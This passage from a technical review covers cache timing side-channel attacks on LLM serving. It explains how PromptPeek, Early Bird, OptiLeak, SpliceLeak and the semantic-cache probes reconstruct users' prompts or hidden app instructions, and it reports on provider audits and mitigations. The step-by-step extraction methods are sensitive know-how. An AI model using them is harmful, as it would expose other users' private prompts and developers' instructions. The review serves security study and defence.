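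The attacker then tries values for the first field and fills the later ones with random content. After a hit, they move on to the next field. To choose likely values, the researchers used about 16,000 descriptions from real conversations between patients and doctors. These show, for example, which diseases are common at which ages.

The table shows how often each guessing method succeeded under realistic limits of five minutes, 5,000 requests per minute and a cache of 250,000 tokens.

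| Source of the guesses | Disease history correct | Symptoms correct | Whole form correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values based on the patient data | 45.5% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| A simple statistical classifier | 54.0% | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| Word-by-word probabilities | 62.0% | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| A fine-tuned language model | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attack's best-known result, 62% exact extraction, covers only the disease field. Zheng and colleagues recovered the whole form in one case out of eight at best. The runs behind the 62% figure also took 348 seconds on average, longer than the five-minute limit. Random values did nearly as well on this field, so the attack probably owed much of its success to some diseases being common. The language model failed because it needed too many attempts, but without limits it found 54% of the diseases.

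The attacker also doesn't learn who filled in the form. Zheng and colleagues call this a significant limitation.

### PromptPeek: reading the order of replies

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented PromptPeek, an attack that reconstructs prompts on SGLang. It relies on a scheduling rule called longest prefix match, which first serves the waiting request with the most cached tokens. This rule was SGLang's default at the time, but by 2026, according to Sun and Xiao, SGLang served requests in order of arrival by default.

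Suppose a victim has sent "My client wants to sue her landlord", and the attacker has already recovered "My client wants to". A language model on the attacker's own computer suggests "buy", "sue" and "know" as the next word. The attacker also makes dummy requests using a very unlikely token, such as "%".

The attacker sends enough dummy requests to keep the engine busy, so later requests have to wait. Running the dummy requests also stores the text "My client wants to %" in the cache. The scheduler then sorts the waiting requests.

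| Waiting request | Cached tokens | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Dummies sent before the guesses | 5 | First |
| "My client wants to sue" | 5 | Second |
| Dummies sent after the guesses | 5 | Third |
| "My client wants to buy", "My client wants to know" | 4 | Last |

If one guess returns between the two groups of dummies, it is correct. If all the guesses return last, none is correct. The attacker therefore needs only the order of the replies and doesn't have to measure small time differences.

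The attacker can check whether the victim's prompt is still cached by resending an old wrong guess. The guess entered the cache after the victim's prompt, so if the engine has evicted the guess, it has probably evicted the prompt too.

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. The table compares an attacker who knows nothing about the prompt with one who knows the template and is trying to recover the user's input.

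| Type of prompt | Nothing known: fully recovered | Guesses per token | Template known: fully recovered | Guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 templates with blanks, from an online marketplace | 31% | 212 | 94% | 132 |
| 153 prompts that give the model a role | 78% | 126 | 99% | 68 |
| 1,000 simple instructions | 90% | 172 | 99.7% | 50 |

The paper's average success rates of 95 to 99% include partly recovered prompts. By that measure, an attacker with no prior knowledge succeeded on 87% of the marketplace prompts, but fully recovered only 31%.

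Over 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but a few took thousands, which makes the averages much higher. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. Names and rare terms are often the most sensitive part of a prompt and the hardest to guess. Numbers in a known form are much easier to guess. In one template, the attack found a user's sex, age, weight and height with 60 guesses.

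These counts leave out the dummy requests. Wu and colleagues say that each group of dummies should be larger than the number of requests the server can run at once, which was 16. In these tests, they sent one guess at a time. If they followed this rule, each guess took at least 35 requests, and the 60-guess example took at least 2,100.

In the original paper, PromptPeek reconstructs unknown text token by token. Addagada instead describes it as choosing among known prompts by comparing timing patterns, which is an easier task.

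### Early Bird: timing the first token

The attack by Song and colleagues, often called Early Bird, targets an app's hidden instructions. The attacker sends the app a message so that the engine stores these instructions, then sends guesses directly to the model and times the first token of each reply. This attack doesn't depend on how the engine orders requests.

Because response times drift, the attacker compares each guess's response time with that of a second prompt that differs only in its last token, a rare one, so it will almost certainly miss the cache. A single comparison had a true-positive rate of 0.88 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. That false-positive rate is too high, because an attacker who makes five wrong guesses for a token would accept one of them about 40% of the time. With ten comparisons per guess, the rates improved to 0.99 and 0.003.

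The attack needed an average of 5.57 guesses per recovered token. Each guess took ten comparisons of two prompts, which gives the 111 requests per token mentioned earlier. That figure excludes the requests that clear the cache between measurements. Clearing took about five seconds, so an attacker who clears the cache before every comparison needs more than four and a half minutes per token.

Song and colleagues took 200 target prompts from a collection of over 350,000 synthetic system prompts and trained their guessing model on the rest. They gave up on a token after 80 wrong guesses. On the half of the targets where the attack did best, it recovered an average of 11.6 tokens. The longest recovery was 81 tokens.

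The attack therefore mostly recovered opening phrases, such as the statement that the app is a travel planner. A developer's valuable instructions are more likely to come later. Song and colleagues attribute this limit to the guessing model rather than the timing, and expect a better model to recover more.

### OptiLeak: training the guesser

In *OptiLeak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the guesses by training the model that proposes the tokens. They kept PromptPeek's method of detecting a cache hit.

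The researchers first fine-tuned a language model on questions from the victim's field, such as medicine. They then looked for "hard tokens", the correct tokens that the fine-tuned model still ranked low among its guesses. In "Patient presents skin rash", for example, "skin" ranked 478th. Finally, they trained the model to prefer each hard token to the wrong token it had confidently ranked first.

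The table gives the average number of guesses per token on three sets of questions, using a small guessing model with 3 billion parameters.

| Questions | Untrained | After fine-tuning | After hard-token training | Fully recovered within 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench (finance) | 240.8 | 20.8 | 19.3 | 90% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 42.0 | 26.4 | 21.6 | 55% |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 628.5 | 220.9 | 208.7 | 31% |

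Ordinary fine-tuning produced nearly all of the roughly 12-fold improvement that Wang and colleagues emphasize on the finance questions. It works well there because the questions resemble one another. The new hard-token method reduced the number of guesses by only 5 to 18%. Larger guessing models did no better than the small one.

The attacker also has to know the victim's field. On the medical research questions, a model trained on finance data needed 54% more guesses than an untrained one. Training on the medical exam questions reduced the number of guesses by 23%, compared with 67% for training on matching data.

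As with PromptPeek, the counts leave out the dummy requests. The attack sends up to 20 guesses at a time with 20 dummies on each side, so even a token found in the first round can take 60 requests.

### Caches that match on meaning

A semantic cache stores complete answers and reuses them for questions with a similar meaning. It turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for a stored question whose embedding is close enough. "Recommend a comedy film" might therefore get the answer stored for "Which funny film should I watch?". Returning a stored answer takes milliseconds, while generating a new one can take seconds, so the difference is easy to see even over the internet.

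When a shared cache matches prompts by similarity, an attacker can get a hit without knowing the victim's exact words or the text that came before them. A hit shows only that someone asked something similar, and the attacker can't recover the question one word at a time. But if the app returns the stored answer unchanged, the attacker can also read what the model wrote for the victim.

Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could link a named person to an illness. They used GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, and had the victim ask for help planning a meeting about a patient. The attacker sent one to five differently worded probes about a pairing such as Alice and heart disease.

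| What the victim had asked about | Flagged with one probe | Flagged with five probes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and heart disease | 81.4% | 95.4% |
| Alice and a different illness | 11.6% | 15.2% |
| Someone else with heart disease | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Something unrelated | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The researchers report an average false-positive rate of 5.6% for five probes. Half the non-matching questions in that average were unrelated and easy to rule out. For an attacker who already knows that Alice is ill and wants to find out which illness she has, the rate is closer to 15%.

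The legal part of InputSnatch also attacks a semantic cache and doesn't fill in a template. Zheng and colleagues grouped 200,000 legal questions by meaning and chose probes that covered as many of the groups as possible. They then used the probes to look for questions that GPT-4 had written in 13 areas of law. Their success rate ranged from 43% for infringement to 100% for traffic accidents and two other areas. A probe succeeded if it was close enough in meaning to hit the cache, so the attacker learns what the question was about but not the victim's wording.

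### Passages reused anywhere in a prompt

Many apps use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. A prefix cache often can't reuse the results computed for these passages because each user's prompt starts differently. LMCache, an add-on for engines such as vLLM, stores the results in chunks of 256 tokens and can reuse them anywhere in a prompt, recomputing some of them to fit the new context.

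Sun, Liu and colleagues describe SpliceLeak, an attack on this kind of cache. The victim's prompt consists of private text, such as a medical profile, followed by a passage that the attacker also knows. The attack recovers the private text backwards, starting with the token just before the passage.

The attacker first estimates the length of the private text from response times, which rose by 38.6 milliseconds per full chunk and 0.13 milliseconds per leftover token. The attacker then sends filler of the right length, a guess at the last private token, and the known passage. According to Sun and colleagues, a correct guess leaves the engine less to recompute. In their example, the first output token took 42 milliseconds after a correct guess and about 180 milliseconds after a wrong one.

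They report recovering all ten target tokens in each of 65 tests, using 63 requests per token. For each token, they gave the attacker 21 candidates that always included the right one, and the attacker measured each candidate three times. The tests therefore show that an attacker can use timing to identify the right candidate, but not that an attacker could come up with it. The researchers expect free text to require 100 or more candidates.

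Two other points make the result less convincing. The second step needs the exact length of the private text, but the researchers report estimating it only to within 30 tokens, which leaves up to 61 lengths to try. It is also unclear why one correct token should matter so much after a long stretch of wrong filler, since the filler also affects the results for the passage.

In a separate test, the attacker knew the whole template and had to pick the patient's illness from five options. The attack always succeeded and took about 21 requests. But here a correct guess made the prompt match from its first token, so an ordinary prefix cache would have leaked the same information.

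## Which commercial services share caches between customers?

In autumn 2024, at least seven commercial services shared prompt caches among all their customers. As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, DeepSeek and Fireworks say they keep customers' caches separate on their hosted models. People who reach a model through the same reseller or app may still share a cache if the provider treats them all as one customer.

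### How the Stanford audit worked

Gu and colleagues at Stanford tested 17 providers by comparing two sets of response times. To ensure a cache miss, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. The chance that two such prompts share their first 15 tokens is below 1 in 10^25. To attempt a cache hit, they sent a random prompt up to 25 times from a "victim" account, then sent a prompt with the same beginning from an "attacker" account. They collected 250 response times of each kind in random order so that a busy period on the service would affect both sets.

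The first test used a single account repeating its own prompt. If it detected caching, later tests changed the last 5% of the prompt, then used two users in the same organization, and finally two unconnected customers. A test with 25 victim requests per sample cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models.

To compare the times, they used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the point where the two sets differ most. Suppose 80% of attempted hits but only 40% of misses return within half a second, and no other cut-off gives a larger gap. The gap, D, is then 0.4. If the service had no cache, the chance of a gap at least this large in the expected direction would be roughly

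p = exp(−2D² × nm ÷ (n + m))

where n and m are the numbers of samples. With 250 of each, this is exp(−40), or about 4 in 10^18.

Gu and colleagues counted caching as detected only if the p-value was below one in 100 million, which requires a gap of about 0.27. Without a cache, both procedures measure the time the service takes to process an unfamiliar prompt. The test doesn't depend on how those times vary, so an erratic server can't push the false-alarm rate above the threshold. They also tightened the threshold when they ran several versions of a test. They examined 44 combinations of model and level of sharing, so the chance of any false alarm in the audit was below one in two million.

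### What the audit found

The audit detected caching at eight of the 17 providers, seven of which shared the cache among all customers. In the table, average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for distinguishing attempted cache hits from misses. Guessing would score 0.5. When the researchers had two ways to time a service, the table gives the better score.

| Provider | Model | Widest sharing detected | Victim requests needed | Average precision |
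|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate | Llama 3 8B | All customers | 1 | 1.00 |
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 1 | 0.90 |
| Fireworks | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 1 | 0.79 |
| Deep Infra | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 5 | 0.84 |
| Lepton | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 5 | 0.71 |
| Microsoft Azure | text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 25 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI | text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 25 | 0.79 |
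| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | One organization | 1 | 0.86 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | One organization | 1 | 0.84 |

OpenAI appears twice because its two models shared caches differently. The results for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku matched the companies' documentation at the time, which is good evidence that the method works.

On Replicate, the p-value for sharing between customers was 8.6 × 10^-150. This is the smallest value possible with 250 attempted hits and 250 misses, so every attempted hit must have been faster than every miss. Replicate reported its processing time with each response, which removed network delay from the measurement. More than half of the services reported their processing time, often in undocumented fields.

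The researchers gave providers at least 60 days to respond before publishing. At least five made changes, but the researchers name only OpenAI, which fixed its embedding model, so the audit doesn't show whether Replicate or Deep Infra, for example, still shares its cache in 2026.

### What a missing detection means

DeepSeek was among the nine providers where the audit detected no caching, although the company had announced a cache in August 2024. DeepSeek's responses include the number of prompt tokens read from the cache, and these counts confirmed that some of the audit's prompts hit the cache. But the hits were not measurably faster than the misses (p = 0.75). The counts also showed that DeepSeek kept different users' caches separate.

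Gu and colleagues don't explain why the hits were no faster. DeepSeek (2024) had advertised that caching cut the time to first token from 13 seconds to half a second for a 128,000-token prompt. At that rate, caching 5,000 tokens would save at most about half a second. DeepSeek keeps its cache on disk, so the time taken to read the cached results, along with changes in load, may have hidden the saving.

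A missing detection can also mean that the two requests went to servers with separate caches, or that the evidence fell short of a very strict threshold. On Deep Infra, the test for sharing between customers gave a p-value of 0.000065 with one victim request. Many researchers would consider that strong evidence, but the audit did not count it as a detection. With five victim requests, the p-value fell to 7.5 × 10^-38.

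Services also change. The audit detected no caching at Groq in 2024, but Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, found it there in late 2025.

### A leak about the model

Gu and colleagues inferred that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small is decoder-only because the model responded faster even when only the beginning of a prompt matched that of an earlier prompt. The model's output changed with the new ending, so the service was not returning a stored answer. The inference assumes that the model is a transformer.

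Cache hits were also visible in the output. In one series of 25 identical requests, six responses took 32 to 39 milliseconds and the rest took at least 76. The six fast responses all contained the same list of numbers, which differed very slightly from the usual one. Gu and colleagues suspect that the cache stored its results at lower precision. The first hit came on the tenth request, which helps explain why the audit needed so many victim requests for this model.

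Gu and colleagues suggest keeping such details of a model secret by turning caching off or by delaying hits until they take as long as misses. If they are right about the lower precision, delayed hits would still be detectable from the numbers the service returns.

### What providers promise in late 2026

The next table is based on October and November 2026 documentation from OpenAI, Google Cloud and Fireworks, and on Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation* and *Context Caching*. The Azure row is based on information from Microsoft, and the last row on vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*.

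| Service | Who can share a cache | How long entries last | How a customer can separate its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organization, within one processing region | On newer models, at least 30 minutes or 12 hours; at most 24 hours | A cache key for each user |
| OpenAI models on Azure | One subscription | Up to an hour after last use, or longer with extended retention | Separate subscriptions |
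| Anthropic's own API | One workspace within an organization | 5 minutes by default, or 1 hour | Separate workspaces |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock, or managed by Google | One organization | 5 minutes by default, or 1 hour | Separate organizations |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | One project | Up to 24 hours for automatic caching | Separate projects |
| DeepSeek | One account | Usually a few hours to a few days | A user ID |
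| Fireworks, shared models | One account | Minutes to hours | An isolation key |
| Fireworks, dedicated deployment | Everyone using the deployment | Minutes to hours | An isolation key |
| vLLM | Everyone using the server | Until the server needs the memory | A cache salt |

At least two providers besides OpenAI have narrowed their sharing since the audit. Fireworks now gives each account its own cache on its shared models and cites timing attacks as a reason. Anthropic separates caches by workspace as well as by organization on its own API. Anthropic's main interface caches prompts only when developers turn caching on.

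Some caches now keep entries for longer. When OpenAI launched prompt caching in 2024, it always removed entries within an hour of their last use, but it now keeps some for up to a day. For some models, Google Cloud moves entries that no longer fit in memory to slower storage. Longer retention gives an attacker more time to check a single guess, but it also makes it harder to clear the cache between guesses, as the token-by-token attacks require.

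OpenAI's rules for matching prompts should also hinder those attacks. On models from GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI caches only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens and by default matches them only at the ends of messages. An attacker can't work through a long private message a few words at a time, because a partly correct message doesn't produce a cache hit. They can still check whether a complete document they already have is in the cache.

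An attacker who shares a cache with a victim may not need to measure response times. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and DeepSeek all report how many prompt tokens came from the cache, because they charge less for them. Noisy response times therefore don't protect customers of these services, and whether they are exposed depends on who shares their cache.

### vLLM's salt and the vulnerability notice

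The operator of a vLLM server decides who shares its cache by giving requests the same or different cache salts. W&B, which runs models for other companies, lets its customers choose the salts.

A salt works only if the attacker can't send the same one, so if a server accepts salts directly from users, those salts have to be hard to guess.

The option was the response to a vulnerability. OSV's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* (CVE-2025-46570, May 2025) lists all versions before 0.9.0 as affected and rates the severity as low. The test behind the notice used a model with 70 billion parameters and blocks of two tokens. Response times distinguished cache hits from misses almost perfectly when eight tokens matched (area under the ROC curve 0.99), but barely better than guessing when one token matched (0.571), because one token doesn't fill a block.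 vLLM's usual blocks of 16 tokens make an attacker's guesses much harder.

The notice lists version 0.9.0 as fixed. The fix, which the contributor dr75 (2025) proposed that April, adds the salt as an optional field, so an operator who upgrades but sends no salts still has a shared cache.

### Many users behind one account

OpenRouter is a gateway that gives its customers access to many providers' models through one account. By default, it sends their requests to each provider under OpenRouter's own credentials, so the provider sees a single customer. Customers can also supply their own provider credentials.

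Between 12 November and 8 December 2025, Fahey tested whether this merges caches at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, using one model at each. Fahey followed the Stanford audit's method, with 250 pairs of measurements and prompts of 4,096 tokens, but also read the reported counts of cached tokens. The table shows the results for two different customers.

| Provider | Direct access | OpenRouter, default | OpenRouter, own credentials |
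|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | All responses that reported a count were hits | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Hits were faster (p = 4 × 10^-15) | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | 4.8% of requests were hits | No sharing detected |

The evidence is weakest for OpenAI. Fahey counted sharing as detected from the token counts only if more than half the requests were hits, and only 12 of 250 (4.8%) were. But the prompts were random, so a match of nearly 3,900 tokens can't have been a coincidence. Some sharing did occur, although an attacker would have missed it most of the time.

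The counts were also more reliable than the timings. On OpenAI, timing didn't reveal caching even within a single account, so the lack of a timing difference between accounts is weak evidence that they don't share a cache. On Groq, cache hits within one account were slower than misses, averaging 0.77 seconds against 0.46. Fahey's test flagged this as caching because it checked for any difference between the two sets of times.

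Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct other customers' prompts token by token and couldn't, although Fahey warns of this attack and cites them as having shown that it is feasible. Gu and colleagues' results do support a narrower concern, that one OpenRouter customer could check whether another had recently sent a particular long text, such as an app's leaked instructions.

OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code. Fahey sent an invitation but received no reply. OpenRouter lets customers attach a session ID to their requests, which it describes as a way to keep a conversation with the same provider. Fahey's tests don't show whether OpenRouter has separated its customers' caches since December 2025.

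Sun and Xiao report seeing relays other than OpenRouter merge their customers' identities in live use. Ordinary apps that send every user's prompts under the developer's account have the same problem, unless the developer labels each user's requests with something like DeepSeek's user ID or Fireworks' isolation key.

Fahey described OpenAI's cache key as a routing hint that made cache sharing less likely but couldn't rule it out. The key has since changed. For models from GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI recommends a separate key for each customer or user and says this helps prevent them from probing one another's prompts. OpenAI mostly describes the key as separating token counts and bills, so it would be worth testing whether it also separates response times.

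Separating users' caches costs the developer money. Suppose an app's instructions are 10,000 tokens long and 100 people send one message each before the cached copy expires. At OpenAI's usual rates, storing a prompt costs 1.25 times the normal input price and reusing it costs 0.1 times. With a shared cache, the developer pays to store the instructions once and reuse them 99 times, which costs as much as 111,500 ordinary tokens. With a key for each person, the developer pays to store them 100 times, which costs as much as 1.25 million tokens, or about 11 times more. If each person sends ten messages in that time, separate keys cost about twice as much as a shared cache.

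Google Cloud advises developers who serve many users to match their caches to what each user is allowed to see. An app's users generally can't check whether its developer has done this. Customers of a gateway can at least use their own provider credentials if the gateway allows it.

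## Do cache attacks work on a busy server?

Timing the response to a guess becomes unreliable once a few other customers are active, unless the guessed text is thousands of tokens long. An attacker can instead time their own other requests waiting behind the guess. In tests at half the server's capacity, this method still detected 256-token texts almost without error. At higher loads, it fails mostly because the server has already evicted the victim's text from its cache.

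Researchers measured most cache attacks on machines with little other traffic. Wu and colleagues, for example, counted the guesses PromptPeek made against a single simulated victim. On a real server, other customers' requests delay the attacker's by varying amounts and compete for the memory that holds the cache.

### When the cache fills up

PromptPeek depends on the order of replies, so small delays have little effect on it. But it needs the victim's prompt to stay in the cache until the attack has recovered the last token. When Wu and colleagues added simulated users, the average length of the recovered text held steady up to about 200 users and then fell sharply.

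The 200 users each sent only 40 requests every three hours, or less than one request per second in total. The GPU had 80 GB of memory, and a model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 GB at two bytes per parameter. At the researchers' figure of about 1 MB per cached token, the remaining 54 GB holds at most 54,000 tokens. If each request leaves 300 tokens in the cache, the 200 users fill that space in about four minutes, even without the attacker's own requests.

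With 200 users, the attack also recovered less text once the usable memory fell below 70 GB. However, a service that moves old entries to ordinary memory or disk gives the attacker more time.

### How little traffic it takes

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) timed cache hits and misses on vLLM at increasing numbers of requests per second. At one request per second, hits on long prefixes were clearly faster than misses, except on a very small model. At high rates, the hit and miss times overlapped almost completely on every model tested, because waiting and batching took far more time than the cache saved. A faster GPU also narrowed the gap, since it needs less time to process a miss.

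*Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, by Rana Abu Bakar (September 2026), is the most detailed study of this effect. Most of its seven experiments ran on a small Nvidia machine that was serving an 8-billion-parameter model to real users through vLLM. Abu Bakar sent pairs of requests, one before the text was in the cache and one after, and checked whether the second was faster. Programs called "workers" added background traffic by sending one request after another.

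The table shows the results of 48 runs. The second column gives d, the gap between hits and misses relative to the noise. The last column is calculated from the success rate for one pair, as explained below.

| Background workers | Effect size d | Pairs in the right order | Majority of nine pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 79.0% | 98% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 63.3% | 80% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 61.0% | 75% |
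| 8 | 0.08 | 58.7% | 71% |

Most of the signal disappeared when the first two workers started. The later declines were small enough to be due to chance. When two machines ran one copy of the model together, adding four workers also reduced d from 3.42 to 0.51.

Irregular traffic seems to interfere with the attack most. A single worker that requested short replies cut the average d to 0.06, but individual runs varied widely, and in some the cache hits looked slower than the misses. Such a worker switches rapidly between busy and idle, so it can delay one request in a pair and not the other.

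A larger experiment of 120 runs supports this explanation. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.650 without workers to 0.531 when background requests overlapped the measurements about 61% of the time. It recovered slightly, to 0.574, when they overlapped almost constantly, possibly because a steady load delays both requests of a pair by similar amounts. Of the measures Abu Bakar tried, variation in the number of simultaneous requests best predicted how often pairs came out in the right order, with a correlation of −0.64. The experiment did not record scheduler activity, so the cause remains a hypothesis.

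Real users' traffic complicates these comparisons. Without background workers, d averaged 1.13 in the pilot experiment and 0.25 in a later one on the same machine. The server was still handling users' requests when no workers were running, so ordinary changes in traffic may have affected the signal about as much as the workers did. Abu Bakar also doesn't report the length of the test prompts, although longer matches produce larger gaps. These figures show how quickly a timing signal can deteriorate, but they don't provide a success rate that would apply to other servers.

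### What repeated tries could achieve

An attacker can try to make up for noise by repeating the measurement and taking a majority vote. If each try is right with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of nine is right with probability

P = Σ C(9, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 5 to 9

where C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the nine tries are right. With three tries, the sum is short enough to write out as p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.79, this is 0.49 + 0.39, or about 0.89.

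Nine tries raise the success rate from 79% to about 98% on the quieter server, but only from 63% to about 80% on the busier one, which has two workers. Reaching 98% there would take about 51 tries.

These rates apply to an attacker who has two texts and knows that exactly one is in the cache. Checking a single guess is harder. The attacker can compare the guess with a random text, but if the guess is wrong, neither text is in the cache and each is equally likely to get the faster response. A majority vote then gives a false positive half the time, however many times the attacker repeats the test.

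An attacker who accepts a guess only if it wins at least six of nine comparisons, rather than a simple majority, gets a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.25 on the quieter server, an advantage of 0.65. With two workers, the advantage falls to 0.31. Using the size of each time difference as well as its direction should improve these results.

### Why independent tries are hard to get

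The formula also assumes that the attacker can repeat the test under the same conditions, but each probe leaves a copy of its text in the cache. *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* (obormot, 2026) therefore advises probing each candidate text only once. The blog post suggests that a tester could switch to a fresh API key, but this wouldn't help if all keys share the same cache.

Abu Bakar could repeat the measurement because the test texts were the experimenter's own, but an attacker could not repeat it on a private document that somebody uploaded only once.

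An attacker could try to get several measurements from one long document by testing the first quarter, then the first half, and so on, so that each probe measures only the part that the previous one had not stored. With four probes, each would measure a quarter of the time saved by caching the whole document, but with about as much noise as a single probe of the whole document. Adding the four measurements gives the same total saving with twice the noise, so the attacker would do better to test the whole document once.

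Even when an attacker can repeat the measurement, as with an app's hidden instructions, the errors may not be independent. Song and colleagues counted a token as a hit if more than five of ten comparisons were positive. With a false-positive rate of 0.10 per comparison, independent errors would have reduced the combined rate to about 0.00015. They measured 0.003 on a lab server, 20 times higher. Errors probably came in clusters, for example when the machine briefly slowed down.

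### Unclear results on SGLang

Abu Bakar also ran two small tests on SGLang, the engine that PromptPeek and Early Bird attacked. In both, the average signal was slightly stronger with four workers than with none. d rose from 0.07 to 0.19 on one GPU and from 0.36 to 0.47 on two.

Neither difference was statistically significant. SGLang also shared the hardware with the vLLM service and its real users, so the server was already busy before the extra workers started. The tests therefore don't show whether SGLang loses its timing signal under load as vLLM does.

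### Timing the requests behind the guess

All these measurements time the request that contains the guess. Sun and Xiao's attack, from November 2026, instead times the requests waiting behind it, which a cache hit also speeds up.

Suppose an engine processes up to 2,048 tokens per step and takes requests in order of arrival. The attacker sends a probe containing the 1,024-token text they want to check, followed by 1,024 random tokens. They then send three "listeners", requests that contain only random text and ask for a single token in reply. Listener A has 1,024 tokens, and B and C have 2,048 each. All four requests are waiting when the first step begins.

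| Step | If the text is in the cache | If the text is not in the cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second half of the probe, all of A | All of the probe |
| 2 | All of B | All of A, first half of B |
| 3 | All of C | Second half of B, first half of C |
| 4 | Nothing left | Second half of C |

If the text is in the cache, every listener gets its reply one step earlier.

When the probe runs in its own step, the listeners gain exactly the time that the hit saves in that step. This is why all 16 requests behind a 1,024-token hit gained 68 to 69 milliseconds on an idle server. Responses already in progress also sped up, because their next tokens shared fewer steps with the probe's text.

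An attacker can choose the listeners' lengths so that even a tiny saving makes them finish a whole step earlier. If the engine has to process just 16 more tokens, it pushes 16 tokens of each listener into the next step, and the listener can't finish until that step ends. In Sun and Xiao's test with eight listeners, a 16-token hit made the first seven finish 156 to 162 milliseconds earlier. Timing the listeners gave an advantage of 0.987 in detecting the hit, compared with only 0.07 from the probe's own response time.

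### Finding the steps on a busy server

On a busy server, the attacker doesn't know how much of each step other customers are using. Sun and Xiao solve this by placing listeners on both sides of the probe. When the attacker was on another machine in the same cluster, replies from the same step arrived within 0.7 milliseconds of each other in 99% of cases, while a full step took about 150 milliseconds. The attacker can therefore tell which listeners shared a step.

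Suppose the listeners before the probe show that a step has room for ten of them, at 200 tokens each. Four listeners have already gone into the current step when the engine reaches the probe, which contains an 800-token text to check and 200 random tokens. If the text is in the cache, the probe takes up the space of one listener, and five more fit into the step. If it isn't, the probe takes up the space of five, and only one more fits. The attacker can tell whether the text was cached by counting how many listeners from the second group reply along with the first four.

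Queueing affects this count much less than it affects a timing measurement. If other customers' requests delay the whole group by half a second, all the replies arrive later, but the same listeners still share a step. The attacker also gets many readings of a single cache lookup, because the lookup affects every listener behind the probe. None of the listeners contains the candidate text, so the attacker doesn't need to clear the cache between readings.

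Sun and Xiao tested the method while replaying a recording of conversations from Microsoft's Azure service as the other customers' traffic. At loads up to half the server's capacity, the listeners detected texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens with an advantage of at least 0.98. Half capacity was 2.3 to 2.9 requests per second, with about 40 to 50 responses in progress at once.

The probe's own response time did much worse for the 1,024-token texts. At a quarter and half of capacity, its advantage ranged from −0.03 to 0.19, so it was often no better than guessing. In one run, hits and misses typically differed by 1 to 16 milliseconds, while the response times had a spread of 43 to 91 milliseconds. For 4,096-token texts, however, the probe's own time still gave an advantage of 0.79 to 0.97, so a customer checking whether a long contract is in the cache may not need listeners.

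The researchers settled the design before collecting the main data and then repeated the experiment with the same settings, so it is unlikely that they picked the settings that happened to work. An earlier run did worse on 256-token texts, with an advantage of 0.50 on the idle server, because it lacked a final request to keep the last steps full. The method also worked on recorded traffic made up mostly of short API requests, with an advantage of at least 0.98.

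In the main runs with the server at up to half of its capacity, the attack detected 732 of 733 cached texts and raised one false alarm in 782 trials with uncached texts. With so few trials, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.61%. If one candidate text in 100 is in the cache, at least 62% of the positive results should be right. If only one in 1,000 is, that minimum falls to 14%.

### Where the listener attack fails

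Short texts are hard to detect because the listener requests must be several times shorter than the text, and filling each step takes many of them. A reading therefore takes 176 requests for a 256-token text but only 20 for a 4,096-token text. The precise method that detected 16-token cache hits works only on an idle server.

Cache attacks are harder on servers that process more tokens per step. On a larger GPU, where vLLM's default is 8,192 tokens per step, the attacker's advantage for 1,024-token texts was only 0.14 to 0.45, even with two servers and a router that sent the probe to the right server.

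The requests must also arrive in a quick burst, because another customer's request in the middle can spoil the count. If other requests arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, the chance that none arrives during a window of w seconds is

e^(−λw)

Sun and Xiao calculate that when a server is at half of capacity, with 2.27 requests per second from other customers, an attacker testing a 1,024-token text would have to send 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds to have an 80% chance that no other request interferes. The test also includes about 22 milliseconds that the attacker can't avoid, so the full window is about 98 milliseconds and the chance is e^(−2.27 × 0.098), or 0.80. Once other customers send more than about ten requests per second, no burst is fast enough to reach 80%.

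The attack often worked even when other requests interrupted it. For a 1,024-token text, a request that arrived between the groups of listeners caused errors mainly when its length fell within a certain range. The attack misread 24 of 44 cases within that range and 3 of 180 outside it.

A provider's rate limits may hinder such bursts. If the provider enforces them second by second, sending 51 requests at once requires either several accounts or a limit of about 3,000 requests per minute. When the researchers instead sent the requests about 5 milliseconds apart, the advantage fell to between 0.56 and 0.66 for 1,024-token texts but remained at 0.94 or higher for 4,096-token texts.

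Large services are also harder to attack because they run many instances of a model, each with its own cache. A cache-aware router sends a request to the instance that already holds the longest matching text, while a round-robin router sends requests to each instance in turn, regardless of what is cached. The table shows the attacker's advantage in selected tests.

| Deployment | Text length in tokens | At a quarter of capacity | At half of capacity |
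|---|---|---|---|
| Two instances, router follows the cache | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
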